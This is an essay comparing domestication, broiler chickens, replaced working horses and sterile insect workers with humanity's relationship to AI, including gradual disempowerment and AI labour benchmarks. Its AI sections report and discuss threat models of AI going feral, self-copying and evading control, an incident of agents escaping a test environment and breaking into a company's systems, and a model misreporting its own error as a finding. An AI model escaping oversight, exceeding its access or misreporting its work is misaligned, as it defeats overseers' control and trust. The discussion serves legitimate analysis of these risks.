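Domestic animals are among the most successful on Earth by quantity. Lord and colleagues report that humans, livestock and pets make up 94% of the mass of all living mammals. The figure comes from a 2023 estimate by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, who put livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at about 390 million and all wild mammals, including whales, at about 60 million. Livestock therefore account for more than half of all mammal mass. These figures exclude chickens, which are birds, but farmers slaughter more than 70 billion of them a year.

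We can learn little about an animal's life from such numbers, as the modern meat chicken, or broiler, shows. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken side by side on the same modern feed. Two strains came from flocks not bred for faster growth since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 and the 2005 birds 4.2. Since all three ate the same feed, the difference came from breeding.

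Fast growth has made walking difficult for many broilers. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) scored how well 51,000 British broilers could walk at about 40 days old, near the age of slaughter. More than 27% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all. Housing, feed and lighting also affected their walking, so genes are only part of the cause. The breeding that made broilers so numerous has also left their parents chronically hungry. Lord and colleagues note that the parent flocks reproduce badly unless farmers manage their feed intensively, which in practice means giving them much less than they want to eat.

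The science writer Stephen Budiansky nevertheless argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that domestication was a bargain that benefited the animals. In his account, some adaptable, sociable species found food and protection near human settlements, and the individuals that feared people least left the most young, so people did not simply capture and subdue the ancestors of farm animals. The benefit is clear when domesticated animals are compared with their wild relatives. There are more than a billion cattle, while the aurochs, their wild ancestor, died out in 1627. Dogs vastly outnumber wolves.

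Later evidence fits Budiansky's account of how domestication began. Lord and colleagues describe how dry rice farming attracted the junglefowl from which chickens descend. But more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet, and the 4-kilogram broiler is more recent still. If domestication was a bargain, humans kept changing the terms while the animals gradually lost the ability to leave. The animals' lineages also benefited by having more descendants, but a hen with damaged legs gains nothing from the existence of billions of other hens.

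Yuval Noah Harari draws the opposite lesson from the same success. In *Sapiens* (2014), he argues that a species can multiply while its members suffer, and that a rare wild rhinoceros is probably more satisfied than a calf fattened in a tiny box. He has also explained that food and shelter are not enough for a farm calf, because its wild ancestors needed their mothers and needed to play to survive. The calf still feels those needs, although a farmer now keeps it alive without meeting them.

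Harari is right that a species can reproduce successfully while its members live badly, and the broiler chicken is a very clear example. But how well domestic animals live depends on the farm. Wild animals also starve, freeze and die young, and a sheep on a good hill farm may have a better life than its wild ancestors did.

An animal's welfare also depends on what its keeper wants from it. People keep rabbits as pets, raise them for meat and fur, and use them in laboratory experiments. The rabbits' capacity to suffer is much the same in each setting, but a pet may have a name and a vet while a farmed rabbit may live in a wire cage until slaughter.

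Pets often do well because their owners want them to be healthy and affectionate, but owners may also want a particular look. According to Lord and colleagues, some dog breeds have such deformed skeletons that they rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help. Many pugs struggle to breathe through the flat faces that people find appealing. Owners can therefore harm animals they are fond of when the traits they like are only loosely connected to the animals' welfare.

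### Butler's prediction about machines

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a famous novelist, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He thought machines were evolving much faster than living things and would eventually rule the world. Humans would then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler suggested that people might be better off domesticated by machines than in their present "wild" state. Humans treat their animals kindly on the whole, he wrote, because they depend on them. Machines, he argued, would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and would have no reason to eat them. The letter nevertheless ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and it's hard to tell how much of it is a joke.

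In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich quote the letter and point out that many early predictions of this sort were based on the idea that evolution progresses towards greater perfection, with machines as the obvious next stage. Natural selection has no such direction. But Butler's claim about kindness doesn't rely on this mistake, so it needs a separate answer.

His weakest step is to infer that a keeper that depends on an animal will treat it kindly. The poultry industry depends completely on chickens, which has ensured that they exist in enormous numbers but hasn't made anyone treat them well. A keeper that needs an animal's meat, labour or offspring has a reason to protect whatever produces them, and for broilers that has meant rapid growth that harms their legs. The dependence can also end, as it did for draught horses once engines could pull the same loads.

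Dogs might have been a better basis for Butler's hopes. People evolved to care for children and companions, and those feelings extend fairly easily to a puppy. If AI systems valued people for their own sake, or wanted them to flourish, people could live as well as the luckiest pets and perhaps much better. But that would depend on the AI systems' goals, and the history of domestication doesn't explain where such goals would come from.

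### Rob Brooks on human evolution under AI

Domestication can also happen without anyone planning it. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks starts from this point in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?", a 2024 article in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, he explains that people living around 30,000 years ago drove away or killed the more jittery and aggressive wolves near their camps, unaware that they were starting to make dogs. AI could also change human genes by accident, by affecting who has children and how many survive.

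Brooks suggests that human brains might get smaller. Large heads make birth dangerous for mother and baby, and large brains use a lot of energy. If computers stored facts and tracked who did what to whom, the benefits of a big memory might no longer outweigh these drawbacks. He thinks something like this has already happened, because writing and shared knowledge reduced what each person had to remember and human brains have shrunk over recent millennia.

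That history is disputed. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a sharp decrease in human brain size to about 3,000 years ago, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such decrease. The prediction also requires people with smaller brains to leave more descendants. Both of the disadvantages of big brains that Brooks mentions are probably smaller now, because Caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous and few people in rich countries die for lack of the energy a big brain uses.

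Other pressures in his account come from social media and AI companions. He compares social media to a partner that turned into a parasite, because it began by helping people stay in touch and now makes many of them lose sleep and time with friends. If social media affected how many children people had, selection might favour those who can ignore it. AI companions could make people warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or could make their descendants feel less lonely without human company and so become more solitary.

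Brooks calls all of this speculative and says there is a strong possibility that he is wrong. According to SciTechDaily, he also concludes that the genetic effects will probably be small compared with AI's effects on culture and its immediate effects on people's lives and happiness. *Pan-Evo*, which discusses the same idea about brain size, supports this expectation. It notes that gene variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, and that selection could take thousands of generations to make them much more common.

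### Changes within a lifetime

Belyaev's team produced a new generation of foxes every year and let only about one in ten breed. Selection on people would be far slower and weaker, so for the coming decades the useful comparison is with taming rather than domestication. Like taming, AI can change what people know and want without changing their genes.

Skills are the easiest of these changes to measure. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways: with notes and textbooks only, with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

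During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group. Many had apparently relied on it for solutions instead of working them out themselves. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the book group.

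Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the chatbot caused the lower scores. The study was short and used a model from 2023, so it cannot show how large the effect would be over years of schooling. It also measured students' failure to learn skills, which is different from adults losing skills they already have. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring loss. It found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. That study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads could explain part of the drop.

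The tutoring version's result matters as much as the harm. The two chatbots ran on the same underlying model but differed in what their designers wanted the students to do. This resembles the difference between a pet rabbit and a farmed one.

Lost skills are easier to regain than lost genes, but recovery can still become difficult. If every clinic relies on AI, new doctors may never practise without it, and eventually nobody may be left to teach them how. A society can lose a skill this way without any genetic change. It could then be dependent on AI in much the same sense that Lord and colleagues apply to domestic animals, except that their definition also requires evolution.

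### Bred and trained contentment

The students in Bastani's experiment who learned less with the chatbot did not think they had learned less. People can be satisfied with a change that harms them, so asking people how they like life under AI may not reveal whether it is good for them.

In animals, breeding can produce satisfaction directly. The European Food Safety Authority's 2025 opinion *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and the offspring of a line bred for tameness for more than 30 generations. The tame foxes ate more readily when a person was watching, and they had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after someone caught and restrained them. The groups were small, with at most 19 tame foxes and 10 ordinary ones, but crosses between the two had intermediate results,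 as expected if the difference is inherited. The hormone levels suggest that the tame foxes were calmer and had not merely stopped showing their fear.

A fox that has to live among people is better off if it is less fearful, but this doesn't give it more room or a place to dig. A farmer who wants fewer frightened foxes can change their cages or breed less fearful ones, and breeding may be cheaper.

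The philosopher Paul Thompson discusses a harder case, which he calls the blind chicken problem. Blind hens seem to tolerate crowding better than sighted ones and injure each other less. If only an animal's feelings matter, breeding blind hens for crowded farms would make those farms better. Most people feel this would be wrong, but it is hard to say who is wronged. A hen born blind has lost nothing she ever had, and a sighted hen in the same shed would have suffered more.

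Humans bred to enjoy subordination would raise the same puzzle, but people whose wishes change during their lives are an easier case because they had other wishes first. One test is whether they would have agreed to the change beforehand if they had understood it. Another is whether they stay content once they learn how their contentment came about and have a real chance to live differently. Neither test is perfect, because people often come to love things they would once have refused, such as an unfamiliar city or a demanding job, and every upbringing shapes what a child will want.

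Both tests are also less reliable if the system that shapes people's wishes controls what they know and what else they can choose. A company that trains its AI on customers' ratings can raise those ratings by serving customers better or by making them easier to please, and its own figures may not show which has happened. Outside evidence would help, such as results from exams taken without AI, health records, or the choices of people who have lived both with and without AI.

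### AI as the domesticated animal

So far, humans have done the breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication describes the present relationship between humans and AI quite well, with AI in the place of the dog. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI selfish. AI systems vary, successful ones get copied more, and new ones resemble old ones. Those are the basic conditions for natural selection, which usually produces creatures that look after themselves and compete for resources.

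Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also evolved by selection, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed or refused to breed the ones that bit. The outcome depends on who does the selecting. Developers decide which AI models to train further, release or withdraw, and they have reasons to get rid of models that deceive or disobey. In their view, competition between firms need not change this, since airlines also compete and flying has become much safer.

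They don't think this makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to attack, and an army could likewise select AI systems for killing. The worst outcome in their evolutionary argument is AI "going feral", meaning that it would copy itself without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Blind selection could then favour whichever systems were best at surviving and resisting shutdown.

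Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. The breeder scenarios worry them more. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains why. Sheep farmers selected for traits such as wool, which do not help a sheep outwit a shepherd, and domestic animals became easier to control over thousands of years, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make their systems better at deceiving them and escaping. Imperfect control adds to the problem by favouring systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In a small example of this, digital organisms in Charles Ofria's test environment evolved to pause their replication.

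Boudry replied in a *PNAS* commentary and the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that today's AI is still a long way from wild evolution. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry pointed out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. He thinks AI systems only appear to deceive, since their survival does not depend on the result, and that without a request they would "just sit there impassively".

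The comparison with dog breeders is less comforting than Boudry suggests. A breeder who misjudges a dog may get bitten, but a mistake in a widely used AI model is present in every copy. His picture of AI waiting for instructions also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works on its own for hours. Readers of his essay brought up an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can do this without an evolved survival instinct if breaking the rules makes its task easier to complete.

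But Boudry is right that a dog escaping from a garden does not establish a feral population. Likewise, AI would evolve in the wild only if escaped systems kept copying themselves for many generations, with differences that affected how well the copies spread. He and his critics agree that nobody should release AI agents that can replicate themselves.

The stricter definition of domestication raises a point that neither side discusses, which is whether an animal still depends on an environment that people provide. For Lord and colleagues, an animal becomes feral only when its population evolves to live without that environment, as dingoes did in Australia. A barn cat that chooses its own mates still lives on a farm. AI that copied itself freely would at first depend on people as the cat or a rat does, because it would run on chips, electricity and networks that people maintain. People could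 in principle shut those down, but they might need them too much to do it, just as they could always have burned their granaries to get rid of rats but needed the grain.

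## Working horses: what happened when their labour was replaced

In 1890, New Yorkers took an average of 297 rides each on horse-drawn streetcars, according to Access (2007). Horses also carted the city's goods, and on farms horses and mules pulled the ploughs and wagons. Americans depended on these animals about as heavily as they now depend on engines, but this did not protect the animals for long. Working horses differ from cells, mitochondria and sheep in that the system they belonged to stopped needing them.

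### The fall in numbers

For several generations, engines did not reduce the number of horses. Railways took over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and canal boats, and worked in mines. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, puts the peak in England as late as 1901, when 3.25 million horses were at work. The internal combustion engine could do most of their remaining jobs, and by 1924 England had fewer than two million working horses.

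The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Cities gave up their horses faster than farms did. The number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Farmers took longer because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. By 1958, the number of horses and mules on farms had fallen by seven-eighths from its peak, to fewer than 3.4 million, according to a US Department of Agriculture report, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

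Horse numbers fell partly because farmers bred fewer animals. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then, 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and 11% were under four.

Many others were slaughtered. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 2.7 million horses and mules killed for animal food between 1948 and 1958, mostly to feed dogs and cats. This equals roughly 40% of the fall in numbers over those years. Slaughter must have accounted for a smaller share of all the animals that died or left the farms, because farmers were still breeding some foals, which replaced part of the loss.

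The animals that stayed on farms had little to do. Csorba describes a 1956 survey in which two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Numbers reached their lowest point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. By 1999 the country had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, including those off farms. Owners now keep most of them for riding, sport and company. A riding horse probably has an easier life than a streetcar horse did, so today's horses may be better off than their ancestors. But there are far fewer of them, and they are not the same animals whose labour was replaced.

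Horses lost their role because people no longer wanted their work, whereas broiler chickens suffer because of what people want from them. No one had to dislike horses for this to happen. An AI system that coordinated society could likewise harm people without any hostile goal, by no longer paying for things that only people need.

### Why lower pay could not save the horse

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that technology could replace human workers as tractors had replaced horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would first become less important to production, as horses had.

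The replacement of labour can be hard to see in official statistics while it is happening. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that as tractors replace horses, dividing a constant harvest by the number of horses left makes each one seem more productive. He saw the same pattern among telephone operators. A million long-distance calls once took several thousand operators but only a few dozen 30 years later, and most of the jobs had gone. Rising output per worker can therefore mean either that workers are becoming more valuable or that employers need fewer of them.

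A worker who can't compete with a machine might offer to work for less. The theory of comparative advantage seems to imply that this will work. According to the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

A small example shows what the theory does and doesn't promise. All the numbers in it are invented.

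| | Horse | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Acres ploughed in a day | 1 | 20 |
| Loads hauled in a day | 4 | 40 |
| Cost per day | $1 | $4 |

A horse costs a dollar a day in feed, stabling and care. Before tractors arrive, ploughing an acre is worth $2 and hauling a load is worth 50 cents. A horse can plough one acre or haul four loads a day, so it does $2 worth of work at either job, twice what it costs to keep.

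The tractor is 20 times as good as the horse at ploughing but only ten times as good at hauling. Hauling one load means giving up half an acre of ploughing with the tractor but only a quarter of an acre with the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in hauling. As long as tractors are scarce, farmers will use them for ploughing and leave the hauling to horses, which may still earn about as much as before if there is enough to haul.

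Now suppose factories build enough tractors to do both jobs. Competition pushes the price of hauling down to the cost of doing it by tractor, which is $4 for 40 loads, or 10 cents each. The horse's four loads a day are now worth 40 cents. It still has a comparative advantage in hauling, because a day of its ploughing would be worth only 20 cents. A farmer would still gain by hiring it for less than 40 cents a day. But it costs a dollar a day to keep, so its owner loses at least 60 cents a day.

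Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some price at which both sides gain from trading, but that price may be too low to live on. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of England's horses could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed. Leontief wrote in a 1983 newsletter, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2016), that a farmer could not keep his horses and put off buying a tractor by feeding them fewer oats.

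Horses were expensive to keep. Access cites an estimate that a city horse ate 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year, and a British farmer's calculation that growing this took five acres, enough land to feed six to eight people. Businesses compared these costs with the weight of freight a horse moved, much as they would for a machine, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the cropland used to feed America's horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

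Human workers could avoid what happened to working horses if AI stayed scarce. If chips or electricity ran short, firms would reserve AI for the tasks where its advantage over people was greatest, and people could still earn a living from the rest. This protection would weaken as companies built more data centres.

The cost of living might fall along with wages, because AI could make many goods cheaper. Something similar happened with horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors affected feed prices, and that the land it freed almost certainly lowered crop prices. This helps explain why horses and tractors worked side by side for decades, but tractors still replaced the horses. Land and energy are also the goods least likely to become cheap for people if AI companies want them too.

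### How people differ from horses

Leontief thought people could avoid the horse's fate. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He recommended shorter working hours and policies to keep up the incomes of people who worked less.

People can also change jobs much more easily than horses can. Tractors replaced farm workers as well as horses, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the work of at least 1.7 million people a year. The farm workforce shrank greatly, but most of those who left, or their children, found other work. Leontief's forecast of chronic unemployment also failed in the following decades. Conversable Economist points out that US unemployment was above 10% when he gave this warning in 1982 but later fell to 5.5% or lower several times, although incomes became more unequal.

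This record is good evidence that new machines don't always cause mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about AI, because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that tractors could not do, and AI developers are trying to automate those jobs too. Like those workers, horses had other work to move to for most of the nineteenth century.

Owning the machines that replace their labour also protects people. Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family who once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later, machines did most of the work and the family earned little more in wages, or perhaps less, but lived much better because they owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that Leontief omitted the neighbours, about 90% of whom had left farming by then. A similar change across the economy would enrich people with shares in AI companies, but many people own almost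 nothing. Governments could spread ownership more widely or tax the owners, but both again require political power.

Horse numbers fell partly because owners stopped breeding them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and an employer who replaces a worker with software doesn't control that decision. Losing their work would not reduce the human population in this way, though it might make people very poor.

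### Gradual disempowerment

Unlike horses, people have votes, laws, property and money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these protections depend partly on the need for human work. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets cannot run without their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

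Most people can buy things because they sell their labour. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income as pay. If firms paid AI companies instead of workers, they would produce for whoever then had the money. So being customers would not protect people who live on their wages if AI replaced their labour.

States have also needed their citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and fight wars. Drawing on Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to be more responsive. States paid for mass education, for example, because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI could also handle administration and policing, citizens could no longer stop the state by refusing to cooperate.

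Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined the communities which held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. Ideas that AI systems produced and passed to each other would not need healthy human communities to survive. They would be like microbes that can spread to new hosts before the old ones die.

All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision may lose business to faster rivals, and those rivals can spend their profits lobbying for weaker rules. Losses in one area can therefore make another harder to defend.

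How badly people would fare depends on how far the process went. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people might be richer than today through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. American farmers made a roughly similar shift when they stopped using land to grow feed for horses because other uses paid better.

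Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence. Horses are a better comparison because machines replaced their labour, whereas an industrial farm still needs its cattle.

It is hard to measure how much people's political power depends on their being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. This is some evidence that votes protect people who are not needed as workers, but workers may also support pensions because they expect to retire themselves.

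States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison than horses. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens little political say, although it has spent heavily on public services for them. Norway has remained a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. If these cases are any guide, people may be able to keep rights they already have after the state stops needing their taxes, but would find it much harder to win new ones.

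### Resistance and delegation

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force and describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that in real societies, people who feel threatened organise, and countries adopt new technology at different speeds. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

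Expectations can also change the outcome. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their place might act long before it could. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks that it, as well as the technology, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

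Jedlička is right that a forecast of steady decline should explain why resistance would keep failing, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss this. They say people might not notice and coordinate to stop the process, because companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not evidence that it will fail.

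If Jedlička is right, the future is harder to predict but no safer, because people can lose a conflict. Even horses had organised defenders. Olmstead and Rhode mention the Horse Association of America, which blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, but farmers bought tractors anyway. People are in a much stronger position because they can speak and vote for themselves, but strikes only work while employers need the strikers' labour.

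*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) makes a related argument about AI companies. Estep thinks today's language models have no fixed goal, because they serve whatever purposes their users bring. But the companies defend them from attack, buy them more computing power and improve their abilities, which people have long worried an AI would do for itself in pursuit of a fixed goal. As the companies delegate more of this work to the AI, control could pass to it gradually without a hostile takeover.

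Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. This is a large change, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of the decisions Claude makes. A farmer with a tractor does far less of the pulling but still chooses which field to plough. Estep's more serious concern is that reviewers may eventually be unable to follow what they are approving.

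He recommends that people continue to merge with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. He counts training models on human writing as an early stage of this merger, but a company can train a model on someone's writing without needing that person afterwards. Even a closer merger would protect people only while they contributed something the AI could not replace.

### How much work AI could replace in late 2026

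The Remote Labor Index is one measure of how close AI is to replacing human labour as machines replaced the labour of horses. It tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

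The research group Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that allowed the models it was testing too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported this as a discovery about the models instead of its own mistake.

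In November, Epoch reported on six AI models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

These results are compatible because the tests use different kinds of task. A freelance project usually has a clear brief and a finished product that a client can compare with a professional's. Epoch's tasks depend more on knowing how the organisation works and judging what matters. Neither test covers physical work or measures how many jobs have been lost. Together, the results suggest that AI can already replace people on a substantial share of well-defined remote projects but still needs someone to check and correct it on much of the rest.

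The need for a person can end quite suddenly for a particular task. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still has to go through a person, and work that meets 95% may too, but at 100% the person is no longer necessary. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

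People may get little warning from their wages before AI replaces their labour. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes that AI will eventually do everything, which may be wrong. But demand for horses was also high before it collapsed. England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, after decades of competition from steam.

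## Sterile workers: kinship, coercion and the loss of reproduction

Horses lost their place in the economy once people no longer needed their work. An ant colony always needs its workers, yet most workers die without offspring. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, so it isn't obvious how an animal could evolve to leave no descendants, since it would have none to inherit the trait.

The usual explanation for how sterility persists, which *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* summarises, is that the workers' relatives pass on the genes for it. A gene that makes workers feed or defend the colony can spread if it helps their siblings survive, because the siblings probably carry copies of it. The gene can't sterilise every carrier, or it would vanish within a generation. A honeybee queen also carries the genes for being a worker, but she developed differently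 because she ate different food as a larva. She passes those genes to her daughters, most of whom become workers.

### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping will spread. According to his rule, it spreads when

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the helped animal gains, and r is the relatedness between the two.

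Suppose an animal gives up two offspring of its own to help another raise six more. If the animals are full siblings, r is 0.5 and rb is 3, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. If the sibling could raise only three more offspring, rb would be 1.5 and selection would work against helping. If the animals are unrelated, r and rb are both zero, so selection works against giving up even one offspring, however many more the other animal raises.

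Unrelated animals sometimes help each other. Selection can favour this if the helper gets enough in return, but then helping doesn't lower the helper's lifetime reproduction overall. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reserve "altruism" for acts that on average lower an animal's own lifetime reproduction and benefit another. An ant can be altruistic in this sense without recognising its relatives or feeling anything for them.

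### Why three-quarters relatedness is not enough

Sterile workers evolved several times among ants, bees and wasps, and Hamilton suspected that this was because of how these insects inherit genes. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one, so a father gives all his daughters the same genes. Full sisters share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, which makes their relatedness 3/4, compared with 1/2 between a mother and her daughter. It seemed to follow that a female could pass on more copies of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters, which would also explain why the workers in these groups are always female.

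However, colonies also raise brothers, to whom a female is related by only 1/4. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* calculates that in a colony that raises equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to siblings is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2. Raising siblings is then no better than raising offspring, to whom she is also related by 1/2.

*Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* (Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen, 2019) recounts why workers would gain no advantage over having their own offspring by raising mostly sisters if every colony did so. Males would become scarce. With three females for every male, the average male would have three mates, which would make up for a brother's low relatedness to a worker and also make her own sons more valuable to her. At that ratio, a female would gain as much from an offspring of her own as from a sister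 or a brother.

Termites are further evidence against the three-quarters account. They evolved worker castes even though both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, so full siblings are related by 1/2, the same as parents and offspring. *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* reports that Hamilton's suggestion lost support as biologists realised how restrictive its conditions were.

### A mother who mates once

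Ant and termite colonies probably both began with parents that mated only with each other for life, an idea known as the monogamy hypothesis. If a mother has only one mate, her daughter is related to siblings by 1/2 on average, as she would be to her own offspring. Natural selection then favors helping as soon as the daughter can raise slightly more siblings at home than she could raise offspring alone.

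If two males father equal shares of the young, the average relatedness among siblings falls to 3/8. A daughter would then have to raise more than four siblings for every three offspring she gave up. With ten fathers, as in a typical honeybee colony today, she would have to raise nearly two siblings for each offspring. If a new father arrives later, existing daughters are also less related to the young he fathers, which is why the hypothesis requires monogamy for life.

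Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, argue that strict monogamy was necessary for every origin of a permanent worker caste, but not sufficient. They compare it to the single fertilised egg from which a body grows, since both give the members of a new group the highest relatedness their way of reproducing allows. Comparisons between living species indicate that the ancestors of social bees, wasps and ants were monogamous, which supports their argument. Human full siblings are also related by 1/2 but have not evolved into sterile helpers, so this level of relatedness is not enough.

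Some models cast doubt on whether helping could evolve only under strict monogamy. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, simulated families in which mothers mated once or several times. Multiple mating lowered relatedness but made it more likely that at least one of the young would become a helper, and helping often spread faster as a result. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* also found that helpers could evolve when mothers had two or three mates, provided that colonies grew fast enough. But with growth rates measured in a paper wasp, the model predicted that helping could begin only if mothers mated once. Strict monogamy may therefore not always be necessary, but it was probably close to a requirement for real insects.

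### Feeding decides who becomes a queen

Kinship explains why many insects help, but if it were the only influence, far more of them should try to reproduce than biologists find. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so the average relatedness between her workers is only about 0.3. Yet fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries to lay eggs while the colony has a queen, and only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen.

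A female larva would generally pass on more copies of her genes as a queen, because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters'. If every larva became a queen, the colony would die without workers, so selection would produce a mixture of queens and workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that about 56% of honeybee larvae would be expected to become queens if they controlled their own development.

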